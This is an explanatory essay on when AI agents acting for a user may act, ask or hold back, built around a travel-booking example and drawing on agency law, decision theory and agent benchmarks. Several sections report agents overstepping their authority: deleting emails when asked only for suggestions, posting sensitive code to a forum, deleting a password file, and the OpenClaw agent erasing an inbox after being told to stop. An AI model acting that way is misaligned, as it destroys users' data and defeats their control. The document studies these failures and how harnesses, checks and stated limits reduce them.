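An agent can also use records of earlier sessions to fill in missing details, but these often reveal less about the current request than they appear to. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes details of what the user wants done, such as a destination or date, which change with each request, from details of how the user likes things done, such as the price range, which tend to persist. Ana's usual standard of hotel is therefore a better guide to this trip than the dates of her last one. The distinction is not always clear. The researchers' test treats a habit of booking for one person as a lasting preference, which would mislead an agent the first time that user traveled with a friend.

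The researchers tested whether models could fill in such details from a user's history. Without clues from the current conversation, GPT-5 scored 53 out of 100 when the missing value had appeared several times before, 48 when it had appeared once, and 21 when the model had to infer it from other kinds of choices. An example of the last case is predicting that a user wants an economy flight because they chose cheap restaurants and small rental cars. A value that appears once may reflect a preference or an accident. The researchers' method, PREFINE, writes down a guess about the user's preference after each session and keeps it only if it fits the whole history. This raised the three scores to 82, 76 and 40.

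A past choice can be unusual for reasons the record does not show. If Ana left the contractors out of last year's trip because their contracts had not started, that guest list is not evidence of whom she wants this year. Preferences also go out of date. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user whose taste in food changed over a series of tasks. A memory system that retrieved the past text most similar to the current request could not set aside outdated preferences. A summary that the model kept revising worked better, because the model crossed out the spicy food and pork that the user no longer wanted.

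Agents can also apply a user's real preference to the wrong task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's private habits and then set them unrelated professional tasks. In one, the memory that a user skims novels could lead an agent to choose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalog. Depending on the model, such memories shifted 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to maximize this effect, so the figures describe a bad case. They also found that memory software often stored a preference as a general instruction, without the circumstances in which it arose.

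Existing tests do little to discourage this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, points out that tests of preferences reward an agent for following them more closely, and that none rewards it for correctly ignoring a preference that has lapsed. A designer can help by storing each preference with its date and the occasion that prompted it. Ana's agent could then see that she chose the cheapest hotel for a holiday she paid for herself, and would have less reason to book the cheapest hotel for her colleagues.

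## Checking whether the agent may settle the matter itself

Ana's agent can be right about what she wants and still not be allowed to do it. Suppose her past bookings make the agent 95 percent sure that she would want to pay the Lisbon hotel's €400 deposit. The agent can be that sure of her wishes without having her permission to spend money she can't get back.

An agent may therefore need to ask because it lacks information, as with the contractors, or because it lacks authority, as with the deposit. A written rule on deposits could authorize the agent to pay, but evidence about which hotels Ana likes could not. Asking permission to pay is appropriate even when the agent can predict the answer, so a safeguard based only on confidence, such as Matsnev's request-uncertainty score, will miss this reason to ask.

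### What agency law counts as permission

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Brokers, auctioneers and employees are examples. American courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the rules. These rules cover people and organizations, so they don't settle who is liable for a mistake by software. Their test of permission is still useful for any helper that has to interpret instructions.

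Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, authorizes an agent to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and to perform acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when it decides what to do. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty.

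In the casebook's example, someone whose task is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but not a games console. Similarly, an auctioneer hired to sell goods may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things.

Another example is closer to Ana's deposit. A photographer, Pat, authorizes her business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit checks from publishers. Anne understands from what Pat has told her that she may not bind Pat to other agreements. One check has a notice on the back stating that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. Endorsing checks is Anne's job, but given what she understands, she has no authority to give up the claims. Booking a hotel with a non-refundable deposit is similar, because a routine step also creates a further commitment.

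Paying a deposit clearly isn't necessary if a suitable hotel with free cancellation has rooms. It could still be incidental to booking a hotel, depending partly on what is usual between Ana and her agent. According to a business-law textbook from Lumen Learning, the customs of a business, the parties' relationship and the agent's knowledge of relevant facts can all imply authority. An assistant who has paid such deposits all year with Ana's knowledge could reasonably pay this one, but an agent making its first booking has no such history to show whether "arrange a meeting" means reserving rooms or paying for them.

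The agent's 95 percent confidence does not give it authority to pay. Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires the agent to reasonably believe, in accordance with what the principal has expressed to it, that the principal wishes it to act. Ana's own bookings show what she is willing to pay for, but not that she wants the agent to make the payments for her.

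Several other provisions translate easily into rules for software:

- Authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Ana's company freezes all travel at three o'clock, the agent should stop booking even though she has sent no new message.
- A principal can withdraw authority, and the withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. A message telling the agent to stop must therefore reach it while it is working.
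- An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. An agent that starts other agents to help it should not give them more permission than it has.

The Restatement also covers apparent authority. If Ana has led the hotel to believe that her agent may make bookings for her, the hotel may be able to hold her to a booking she hadn't permitted the agent to make.

### When doing more than asked is welcome

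A helper acting within its legal authority still has to decide how closely to follow the request. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) distinguishes five levels of help. The examples and the last column below apply this scheme to Ana.

| Level | What the helper does | Example | When Ana would welcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
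| Literal help | Exactly what she delegated | Books the hotel she named | When her request works as it stands |
| Overhelp | What she delegated and something more | Also draws up a walking route to the meeting room | When the extra work commits her to nothing |
| Critical help | Gets the result by a different method | Books online although she said to phone | When she cares about the booking and not the method |
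| Critical overhelp | Changes the method and adds something | Books online and holds a table for dinner | When she would accept each change separately |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she overlooked, in place of the task | Books nothing because the trip clashes with a product launch | As a suggestion, and hardly ever as an action |

Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish closed delegation, where the client specifies every action, from open delegation, where the client asks for a result. Ana's request is mostly open, because asking for a meeting in Lisbon left some of the searching, planning and choosing to the agent. An agent that followed only her literal instructions would have none to follow when choosing her hotel.

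The drawback is that an agent able to find a better solution is also more likely to produce one the client did not expect. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disputes collaborative conflicts, because they come from the helper's wish to help more. When an agent working under a user's authority disagrees with a request, whether it proposes an alternative or carries one out matters more than the level of help. The agent can tell Ana about the product launch without special permission, but canceling the trip is her decision.

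### How often agents exceed their authority

An agent that overhelps can break the terms of a task without doing visible damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. She has lost nothing important, but the agent made decisions when she had asked only for suggestions.

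The AuthorizationBench test began with 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what a user had authorized. For each case, the researchers recorded the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions went too far. In one case, a user wanted an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it exceeded its authority by first posting sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

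The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, but every task could be completed without them. A simulated user answered when an agent contacted it, and refused anything outside the original instruction. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. A language model judged the results and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 runs about whether the agent had overstepped.

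Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. These figures don't predict how often agents will overstep on ordinary tasks. Every test task is based on a case in which an agent overstepped, which raises the rate. The judge also looked only for actions listed in advance, so the rate leaves out any other violations.

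More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, but Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2 to 19.6 percent. Models may use the extra reasoning to work out how to finish the task rather than whether a step is allowed, but the study did not test this explanation.

The stakes made little difference either. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm, agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs with harm and 20.8 percent without, a gap that could be chance. In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under attack, in 23.5 percent of runs with benign pressure and 17.6 percent of runs where the task contained a malicious instruction. The benign pressures included a permitted route that took more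 steps than a forbidden one, and a person without authority who made a forbidden step sound reasonable. Ana's agent would face the second of these if a hotel clerk wrote that guests normally pay the deposit straight away.

### Why the lower rate among agents that asked is only an association

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the rest. They overstepped less often when they consulted the user in every model setting and every harness, and the difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

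Asking may not explain why there were fewer oversteps, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. An obvious boundary could lead an agent both to ask and to stay within it. The adjustment accounted for broad domains such as travel and finance, but not for how visible the boundary was in each task.

The questions also often came too late to prevent the first overstep. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs that contained any question to the user (68.4 percent), the agent asked only after it had first overstepped. The simulated user, unlike Ana, was always available and never changed its mind. To measure the effect of asking, researchers would have to require a question in randomly chosen runs and compare those runs with the others.

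Giving an agent a way to contact the user does not ensure that it will do so before it acts. The harness can enforce that order by holding a payment until Ana approves it.

### Stating a limit and keeping it in force

Users can reduce overstepping by stating what the agent may touch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested programming agents on harmless requests that made it easy to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but three of the four products in the paper's illustration deleted the password file.

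The researchers wrote 76 of these scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had consented to. When they removed the statement, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of scenarios that also varied the files, the wording and other features, so the larger figures come from cases that are especially sensitive to the statement. The researchers considered it a flaw for a test to include such a statement, because an agent can obey a written boundary without being able to infer one. The results also give users a reason to write their boundaries down.

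*SNARE* (2026), a second test of whether agents cross unstated boundaries, found that they did so in 19.51 percent of harmless programming tasks. In one task, the prompt asked only to move a database to a new format, and all four of the agents shown exposed the passwords of a live system.

A written limit works only while the agent still has access to it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to archive old email. She asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it began erasing that inbox anyway and continued after she twice told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to her computer "like I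 was defusing a bomb", Ahmed (2026) reported for Fortune in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

Yue, who called the incident a "rookie mistake", had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where the instruction to check with her had worked. Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Tom's Hardware attributes the failure to compaction, saying the summary apparently kept the task but left out her instruction to check with her.

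Yue's request had no gap for the agent to fill. She had explicitly reserved the decision for herself, so guessing better which emails she valued would not have entitled the agent to delete any. The failure was that her request had not been stored in OpenClaw's separate memory file, which survives compaction. The agent offered afterward to record it there as a permanent rule. A harness that stored the restriction from the start and checked each deletion against it would not have depended on the model's context to preserve it. A harness should also act on stop messages directly. OpenClaw has a built-in command for this, the single word "stop", but Yue had phrased her messages differently.

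### What the harness contributes

The same model can overstep a limit much more often in one harness than in another. Qu and colleagues tested four agent products on their full set of 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code and 1.1 percent in OpenHands, a harness that tends to stop and ask whether to continue. Asking may not explain the whole gap, because the harnesses differ in other ways and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The test also disabled permission checks, so the Claude Code figure doesn't apply to users who approve each step.

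In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 kinds of task on software systems, such as deleting an outdated branch of code, for a total of 2,208. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of model and harness worked without anyone approving their steps. They changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted.

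Vague targets hurt agents' performance the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9 percent of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6 percent when the reference was vaguest. The potential damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0 percent when it would spread to shared or live systems.

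Likewise, the agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, whereas a dangerous action with a known target leaves no fact to ask for. Paying Ana's deposit is such an action.

A tool for asking may make questions more likely. Ji and colleagues ran one model, Codex-5.1-mini, both in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in a harness called OpenCode:

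| Share of all runs | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped with a question | 31.8% | 10.5% |
| Stopped with only a plan, report or trial run | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Did the intended action and nothing more | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Overstepped | 32.6% | 32.2% |

The researchers conjecture that Codex prompts more questions because it presents asking the user as an explicit action, but they did not test this by adding and removing such a tool. The rate of questions also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses where they tried it, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7 percent of runs. In the last row of the table, the rate of questions tripled but the rate of overstepping did not change, so designers can't assume that more questions will reduce overstepping. The additional questions seem to have replaced silent stops and some correct actions. The models tested are small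 or older, and newer ones may direct their questions better.

### Whether strict limits make agents useless

A critic could object that an agent limited to what its user has expressly permitted would be useless. The Lumen textbook makes a similar point about human agents. If they had only express authority, describing their duties would take too much effort, and outsiders would be reluctant to deal with them. So when a principal tells an agent only to deposit a check, the law also lets the agent drive to the bank. Ana's agent can likewise compare hotels, email them about prices and hold rooms that she can cancel for free, without asking permission for each step.

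The tests give little sign that agents complete much less work when they respect limits. Across AuthorizationBench's 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the completion rate was unrelated to the rate of overstepping. In Qu and colleagues' test, OpenHands overstepped least and had the highest completion rate, 74.8 percent, compared with 69.9 percent for Claude Code. But every task in both tests could be finished without overstepping, which is not guaranteed in real work. If the last suitable hotel in Lisbon requires a deposit by five o'clock and Ana is busy until six, a strict limit could cause her to lose the rooms.

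Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, but people who approve nearly everything can stop reading what they approve. An agent should therefore interrupt the user only when it has a specific reason to check.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The program searches the request, the tool's documentation and the record of earlier steps for evidence that the tool suits the task, that each value has a source, and that the request has no other plausible reading. If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the agent is about to send him $30, the check fails because the tool doesn't suit the task.

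The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with a language model that simply judged whether an action seemed acceptable. On a set of office tasks, ProvenanceGuard still interrupted 13.0 percent of the runs that went on to succeed, but the language model interrupted 31.2 percent. ProvenanceGuard also had a lower error rate on actions that did not match the user's intent, at 18.7 percent compared with 32.4 percent. A more structured check can therefore be both less intrusive and more accurate. It might not flag the deposit, however, since the hotel, the amount and the purpose all have a source. A designer would have to require a source for the permission as well.

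Ana can avoid the five o'clock problem by giving permission in advance, for example for deposits of up to €500 on this trip. The Restatement's rule on consent to otherwise disloyal conduct is a useful model. Under it, a principal can consent to a specified type of transaction as well as a single one, but the agent must disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. If the agent asks Ana for general permission to pay deposits, it should tell her that some are non-refundable.

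### An order of checks

Before any step that changes something outside its own notes, the agent can work through these checks, which put authority before confidence:

1. Look for a prohibition in the user's messages, the organization's rules and the limits stored in the harness. If one applies, do not take the step, however helpful it would be.
2. Look for a permission that covers this act or this type of act, and confirm that nobody has withdrawn it and that nothing has happened to end it.
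3. If there is no express permission, consider whether the task ordinarily requires the step and whether the user would expect it from what she has said.
4. Identify anything else the step would do, such as lose money, disclose information or make a promise in the user's name. The agent needs permission for each of these too.
5. If permission is still in doubt, get the user's decision before acting.
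6. Once permission is clear, consider whether the agent knows enough about what the user wants to choose well.

The choice of hotel passes the first five checks because Ana left it to the agent, which then only has to choose sensibly. The deposit passes the first check, but at the second the agent finds no permission to pay it. At the third, the agent can argue that bookings often involve deposits. At the fourth, it finds that Ana would lose €400 if the dates changed. She has never agreed to that risk, so the decision is hers.

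## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

Once Ana's agent has permission to take a step, it still has to decide whether it has enough information to do so. It will rarely be certain what she wants. One approach from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, is to work out how well each option would turn out on average and take the best one.

### Three options and two thresholds

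In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this method to software that offers help. He considers a single action that the user may or may not want, and writes p for the probability that the user wants it. The software can act, hold back or ask. Each option can turn out in two ways, and each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

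EU(act) = p × A₁ + (1 − p) × A₀

EU(hold back) = p × H₁ + (1 − p) × H₀

EU(ask) = p × Q₁ + (1 − p) × Q₀

Here A₁ is the utility of acting when the user wants the action, and A₀ is the utility of acting when the user doesn't. H₁ and H₀ are the corresponding utilities of holding back, and Q₁ and Q₀ are those of asking.

On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line. Holding back has the highest line near p = 0 and acting has the highest near p = 1. If these are the only two options, the software should switch from one to the other where their lines cross. Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

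p* = (H₀ − A₀) ÷ [(H₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − H₁)]

H₀ − A₀ is what the user loses if the software acts when it shouldn't, and A₁ − H₁ is what the user loses if it holds back when it should have acted. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the first loss is three times the second, the threshold rises to 0.75.

The utility of asking usually falls between those of acting and holding back. A question annoys the user less than an unwanted action would, but it is worse than simply getting a wanted one. There are then two thresholds instead of one. The software holds back when p is below the point where the lines for holding back and asking cross, acts when p is above the point where the lines for asking and acting cross, and asks in between. The same formula gives both thresholds, with the utilities of asking replacing those of acting for the first and those of holding back for the second.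 If the utility of asking is low enough, its line is never the highest and the software should never ask.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, extends this result to any number of options whose expected utilities are linear in p. It excludes actions the user has not authorized from the comparison.

### LookOut

Horvitz's model guided LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely the user was to want the calendar or a new appointment. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the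 user to correct and save. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for the answer.

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them with their own, or skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly. According to Horvitz, the threshold for acting should rise when the user is deep in another task, because unwanted help is worse then, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse.

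LookOut could also offer less help when it was unsure. If a message mentioned a meeting but the program could not tell which day it was for, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. This saved the user some work without leaving a wrong guess to correct. Similarly, Ana's agent could send her a shortlist of three hotels if it had doubts about all of them.

Horvitz's paper reports measurements of when users were ready for help, but it reports no trial of whether LookOut's choices left them better off, so the case for the model rests on the reasoning behind it.

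### Two extra rooms for the contractors

Suppose Ana's agent has found a suitable hotel with ten available rooms at a non-refundable rate, and Ana has authorized it to pay. It knows she needs eight rooms for the team. It has to decide what to do about two more for the contractors. The utilities below are invented for the example.

| Option | If Ana wants the two rooms | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
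| Book them | 1 | 0 |
| Hold back | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask her | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Booking rooms she doesn't want wastes the company's money. If she does want them and the agent holds back, the hotel may fill up, though the contractors could stay elsewhere. Asking gets her the right result either way, but it interrupts her, which is slightly more annoying if the contractors were never coming.

The expected utilities are p for booking, 0.9 − 0.6p for holding back and 0.7 + 0.15p for asking. Holding back and asking are equal when p is 0.27, and asking and booking are equal when p is 0.82, so the agent should ask when p is between those values. If it could not reach Ana, it would book the rooms when p was above 0.56.

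The next table shows how these limits change when one feature of the situation changes.

| Situation | Hold back | Ask | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.82 | Above 0.82 |
| The booking is refundable, so an unwanted one has a utility of 0.6 | Below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.40 | Above 0.40 |
| Asking costs 0.1 more, because Ana is presenting to a client | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.71 | Above 0.71 |
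| The rooms will still be free tomorrow, so holding back when she wants them has a utility of 0.7 | Below 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.82 | Above 0.82 |

A refundable rate more than halves the confidence the agent needs before booking, but it isn't new evidence of what Ana wants. With p at 0.45, the agent should book the rooms even though Ana probably doesn't want them, because canceling two rooms is easier than finding two in a full hotel. The lower limit, which separates holding back from asking, stays at 0.27 because neither option risks an unwanted booking.

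As the penalty for asking rises, the band in which the agent asks shrinks from both ends. In some cases where it would have asked, the agent holds back, and in others it books without asking. A designer who makes an agent ask less often should therefore expect more unapproved actions as well as more missed ones. The agent would stop asking altogether if the penalty were higher than in the first table by about 0.22 with the non-refundable rate, or by 0.03 with the refundable rate.

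An agent has more reason to hold back when it can still act later, because it can keep observing and step in when it knows more. *Proactive Service Agents* calls this the option value of waiting. If the rooms will still be free tomorrow, a p of 0.5 no longer justifies interrupting the user today.

The earlier estimate of p, based on Ana's message to the contractors, was 71 percent. The agent should therefore book if the rate is refundable but ask first if it is non-refundable. If Ana is with a client, 71 percent is almost exactly at the limit between booking and asking, and their expected utilities differ by less than 0.01. Near any limit, the choice hardly matters, provided the agent's estimate of p is sound.

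### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's utilities for asking combine the benefit of the answer with the bother of the question. The value of information separates them. It is how much better the agent's decision is expected to be if it learns a fact first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for a question q as follows:

VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) × (expected utility of the best action given that answer) − (expected utility of the best action now)

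The agent works out the benefit of each question it could ask, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it acts without asking.

If there is a 71 percent chance that Ana wants the rooms and the rate is non-refundable, her agent's best option without asking is to book, with an expected utility of 0.71. If it knew the answer, it would book when she wanted the rooms (utility 1) and hold back when she didn't (0.9), for an average of 0.97. Knowing the answer would therefore add 0.26. By the first table, asking reduces utility by 0.15 if she wants the rooms and 0.2 if she doesn't, about 0.16 on average, so the agent should ask. With a refundable rate, booking at once has an expected utility of 0.88. Knowing the answer would add only 0.09, which is less than the reduction from asking, so the agent should book without asking.

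The 0.26 is also the agent's expected regret, the amount it expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether expected regret predicts when people ask questions. In one experiment, 125 people imagined themselves in situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when they knew nothing about the customer's taste and the list of drinks was long. When the list was short, uncertainty made them more likely to recite all of it.

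In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to carry out a request or to ask about it first. When a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" could refer to two cabinets instead of one, ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100, and a third cabinet didn't raise them further. Making a mistake more serious, for example breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4 points. At least when rating imagined situations, people responded much more to ambiguity than to the stakes. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, since they asked more when the target was vague but not when a mistake could do more damage.

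Some methods choose questions by information gain, which is how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty. This is easier to estimate than the value of an answer because it doesn't require knowing how much the user values each outcome, but it can favor questions that barely help. For example, asking Ana to choose among fifty suitable hotels would remove a lot of uncertainty but improve the trip very little.

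*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that has a language model propose what the user might mean, predict the user's reply to each candidate question, and score what the agent would do next. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was about as accurate as two alternatives, a version of REVOIR that sought information gain and a method that asked until its uncertainty fell far enough, but the alternatives asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

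The researchers also ran a version of the test in which the user could correct a wrong answer afterward. With a small Llama model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions and relied on corrections. The total number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose for every other method. Ana's agent makes the same adjustment when the hotel rate is refundable. Raising the reasoning effort of ordinary agents above a low setting did not produce this adjustment. Those agents asked very few questions, apparently because they used the extra effort to compose a better answer.

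### Which missing facts matter to a whole plan

Horvitz's model deals with one action at a time, but a plan contains many choices, and a missing fact may affect several of them or none. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test that calculates how much each missing fact matters to the plan as a whole.

The test has 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and assigning aircraft to gates. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. The operator, a person or a program, has several facts about the day that are missing from the records or recorded incorrectly. The agent can question the operator, use software that finds the best plan for a given set of facts, and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. The main score depends on the initial plan, because after a rejection the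 agent knows that something is wrong.

Each plan has a loss between 0 and 1. The best possible plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a missing fact is the loss of the safest plan the agent could make without knowing it:

regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact does not hold, loss if it does)

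To find the regret, the agent compares the plans by the worse of their two losses, one if the fact holds and one if it doesn't, and chooses the plan for which that figure is smallest. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask.

This regret is the loss in the worst case, while expected regret weights each case by its probability. For the contractors' non-refundable rooms, booking could lose 0.9 and holding back could lose 0.7. Holding back is therefore the safer choice, with a regret of 0.7 whatever p is. The worst-case measure doesn't require an estimate of p, but it counts an unlikely fact as much as a likely one, so it isn't enough to decide whether a question is worth the interruption.

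In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles, aiming for a short total distance. The records allow vehicle 1 to stay out until 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00. For an agent that has only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353, because the safest plan, which brings the vehicle back by 10:00, is 35.3 percent longer than the shortest plan that a return at 11:40 would allow. For an agent that knows all the other hidden facts, the regret is only 0.007, presumably because those facts already force it into a plan that almost suits the early return.

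The opposite happens with a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. Its regret is 0 for an agent that has only the records and 0.141 for one that knows everything else. A question can therefore gain or lose value as the agent learns other things.

Vehicle 2 also returns at 10:40, earlier than the records show. The same plan is best with or without this fact, even though it sounds as important as the one about vehicle 1. Tang and colleagues call such look-alikes twins, and included 95 to check whether agents can tell useful facts from irrelevant ones.

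A fact can also make the outcome worse without being worth asking about, because it doesn't change the best choice. In a task about blending candy, the highest possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup were still what the records say, but the best blend would be the same, so that price has a regret of 0 once the other facts are known. The price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093. Similarly, if flights to Lisbon have gone up by the same amount in both of Ana's free weeks, the trip will cost more, but her choice of week stays the same.

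### What the agents found out

Four models attempted every task twice, once with the hidden facts available only by asking a simulated operator and once with all the facts in the initial request. When the models had to ask, 58 to 98 percent of their initial plans could not be carried out, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had the facts from the start. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, had an average loss of 0.60 when it had to ask and 0.03 when it did not, so planning was not its main difficulty.

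The table shows how much the models learned before submitting their initial plans.

| Model | Questions per task | Initial plans that could not be carried out | Relevant facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

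The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 percent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 percent of the look-alikes. An agent that asked about objects at random would learn both at about the same rate, so these models did only slightly better than random. On 17 of the larger tasks, even this advantage disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task on these, and learned 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the look-alikes.

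Revisions reduced the loss, but they also hid the differences between models. After up to two rejections, the three models that asked questions had average losses between 0.42 and 0.45, although their initial losses had ranged from 0.60 to 0.82. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, and its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62.

In the test, the operator answers only questions about particular objects, so "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. The researchers made this rule to stop agents from collecting every fact at once. It makes asking harder than it would be for Ana's agent, since a real dispatcher might well answer such a question with the one fact that matters, and Ana could too. The results therefore measure how well agents work out for themselves what could change a plan, and probably understate what an agent could learn from a cooperative user.

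### How people answered

Tang and colleagues recruited 19 participants to see how people would play the operator. The participants completed 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. They were not experts in routing or staffing, so the researchers gave them notes with the hidden facts and a check of each plan. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in every session.

People's replies averaged 24 characters, compared with 35 for a language model that had only been told to play the operator. They differed more in how they responded to a wrong plan. People left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43 percent of their replies, compared with 7 percent for the model, and often said only that the plan was wrong.

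As a result, the simulation made the agent's initial plans look worse than they were with people, and its recovery look slightly better. With the simulated operator, 48.5 percent of initial plans could not be carried out, compared with 32.9 percent with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1 percent and 7.6 percent.

The researchers then built a second simulated operator, CalOp, to match the habits of the human participants, and used it in the main test of the four models. CalOp withheld the correcting fact in 48 percent of its replies to wrong plans. The researchers also ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks with each simulated operator. When the agent had to ask for the facts, 14 of its initial plans could not be carried out with the first operator, and 16 with CalOp. When it received all the facts at the start, the numbers were 2 and 1. The gap between asking for the facts and being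 given them does not depend on which simulated operator the researchers used.

Terse replies also cause problems for agents that act first and expect a correction. If Ana receives a complete booking and answers "no, that's not right", her agent can't tell whether the hotel, the week or the guest list is wrong. Designers should include the work of finding out what to change when they set the utility of a mistaken but refundable booking. If that work lowers the utility from 0.6 to 0.3, the agent should again ask at 71 percent.

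### Guessed utilities

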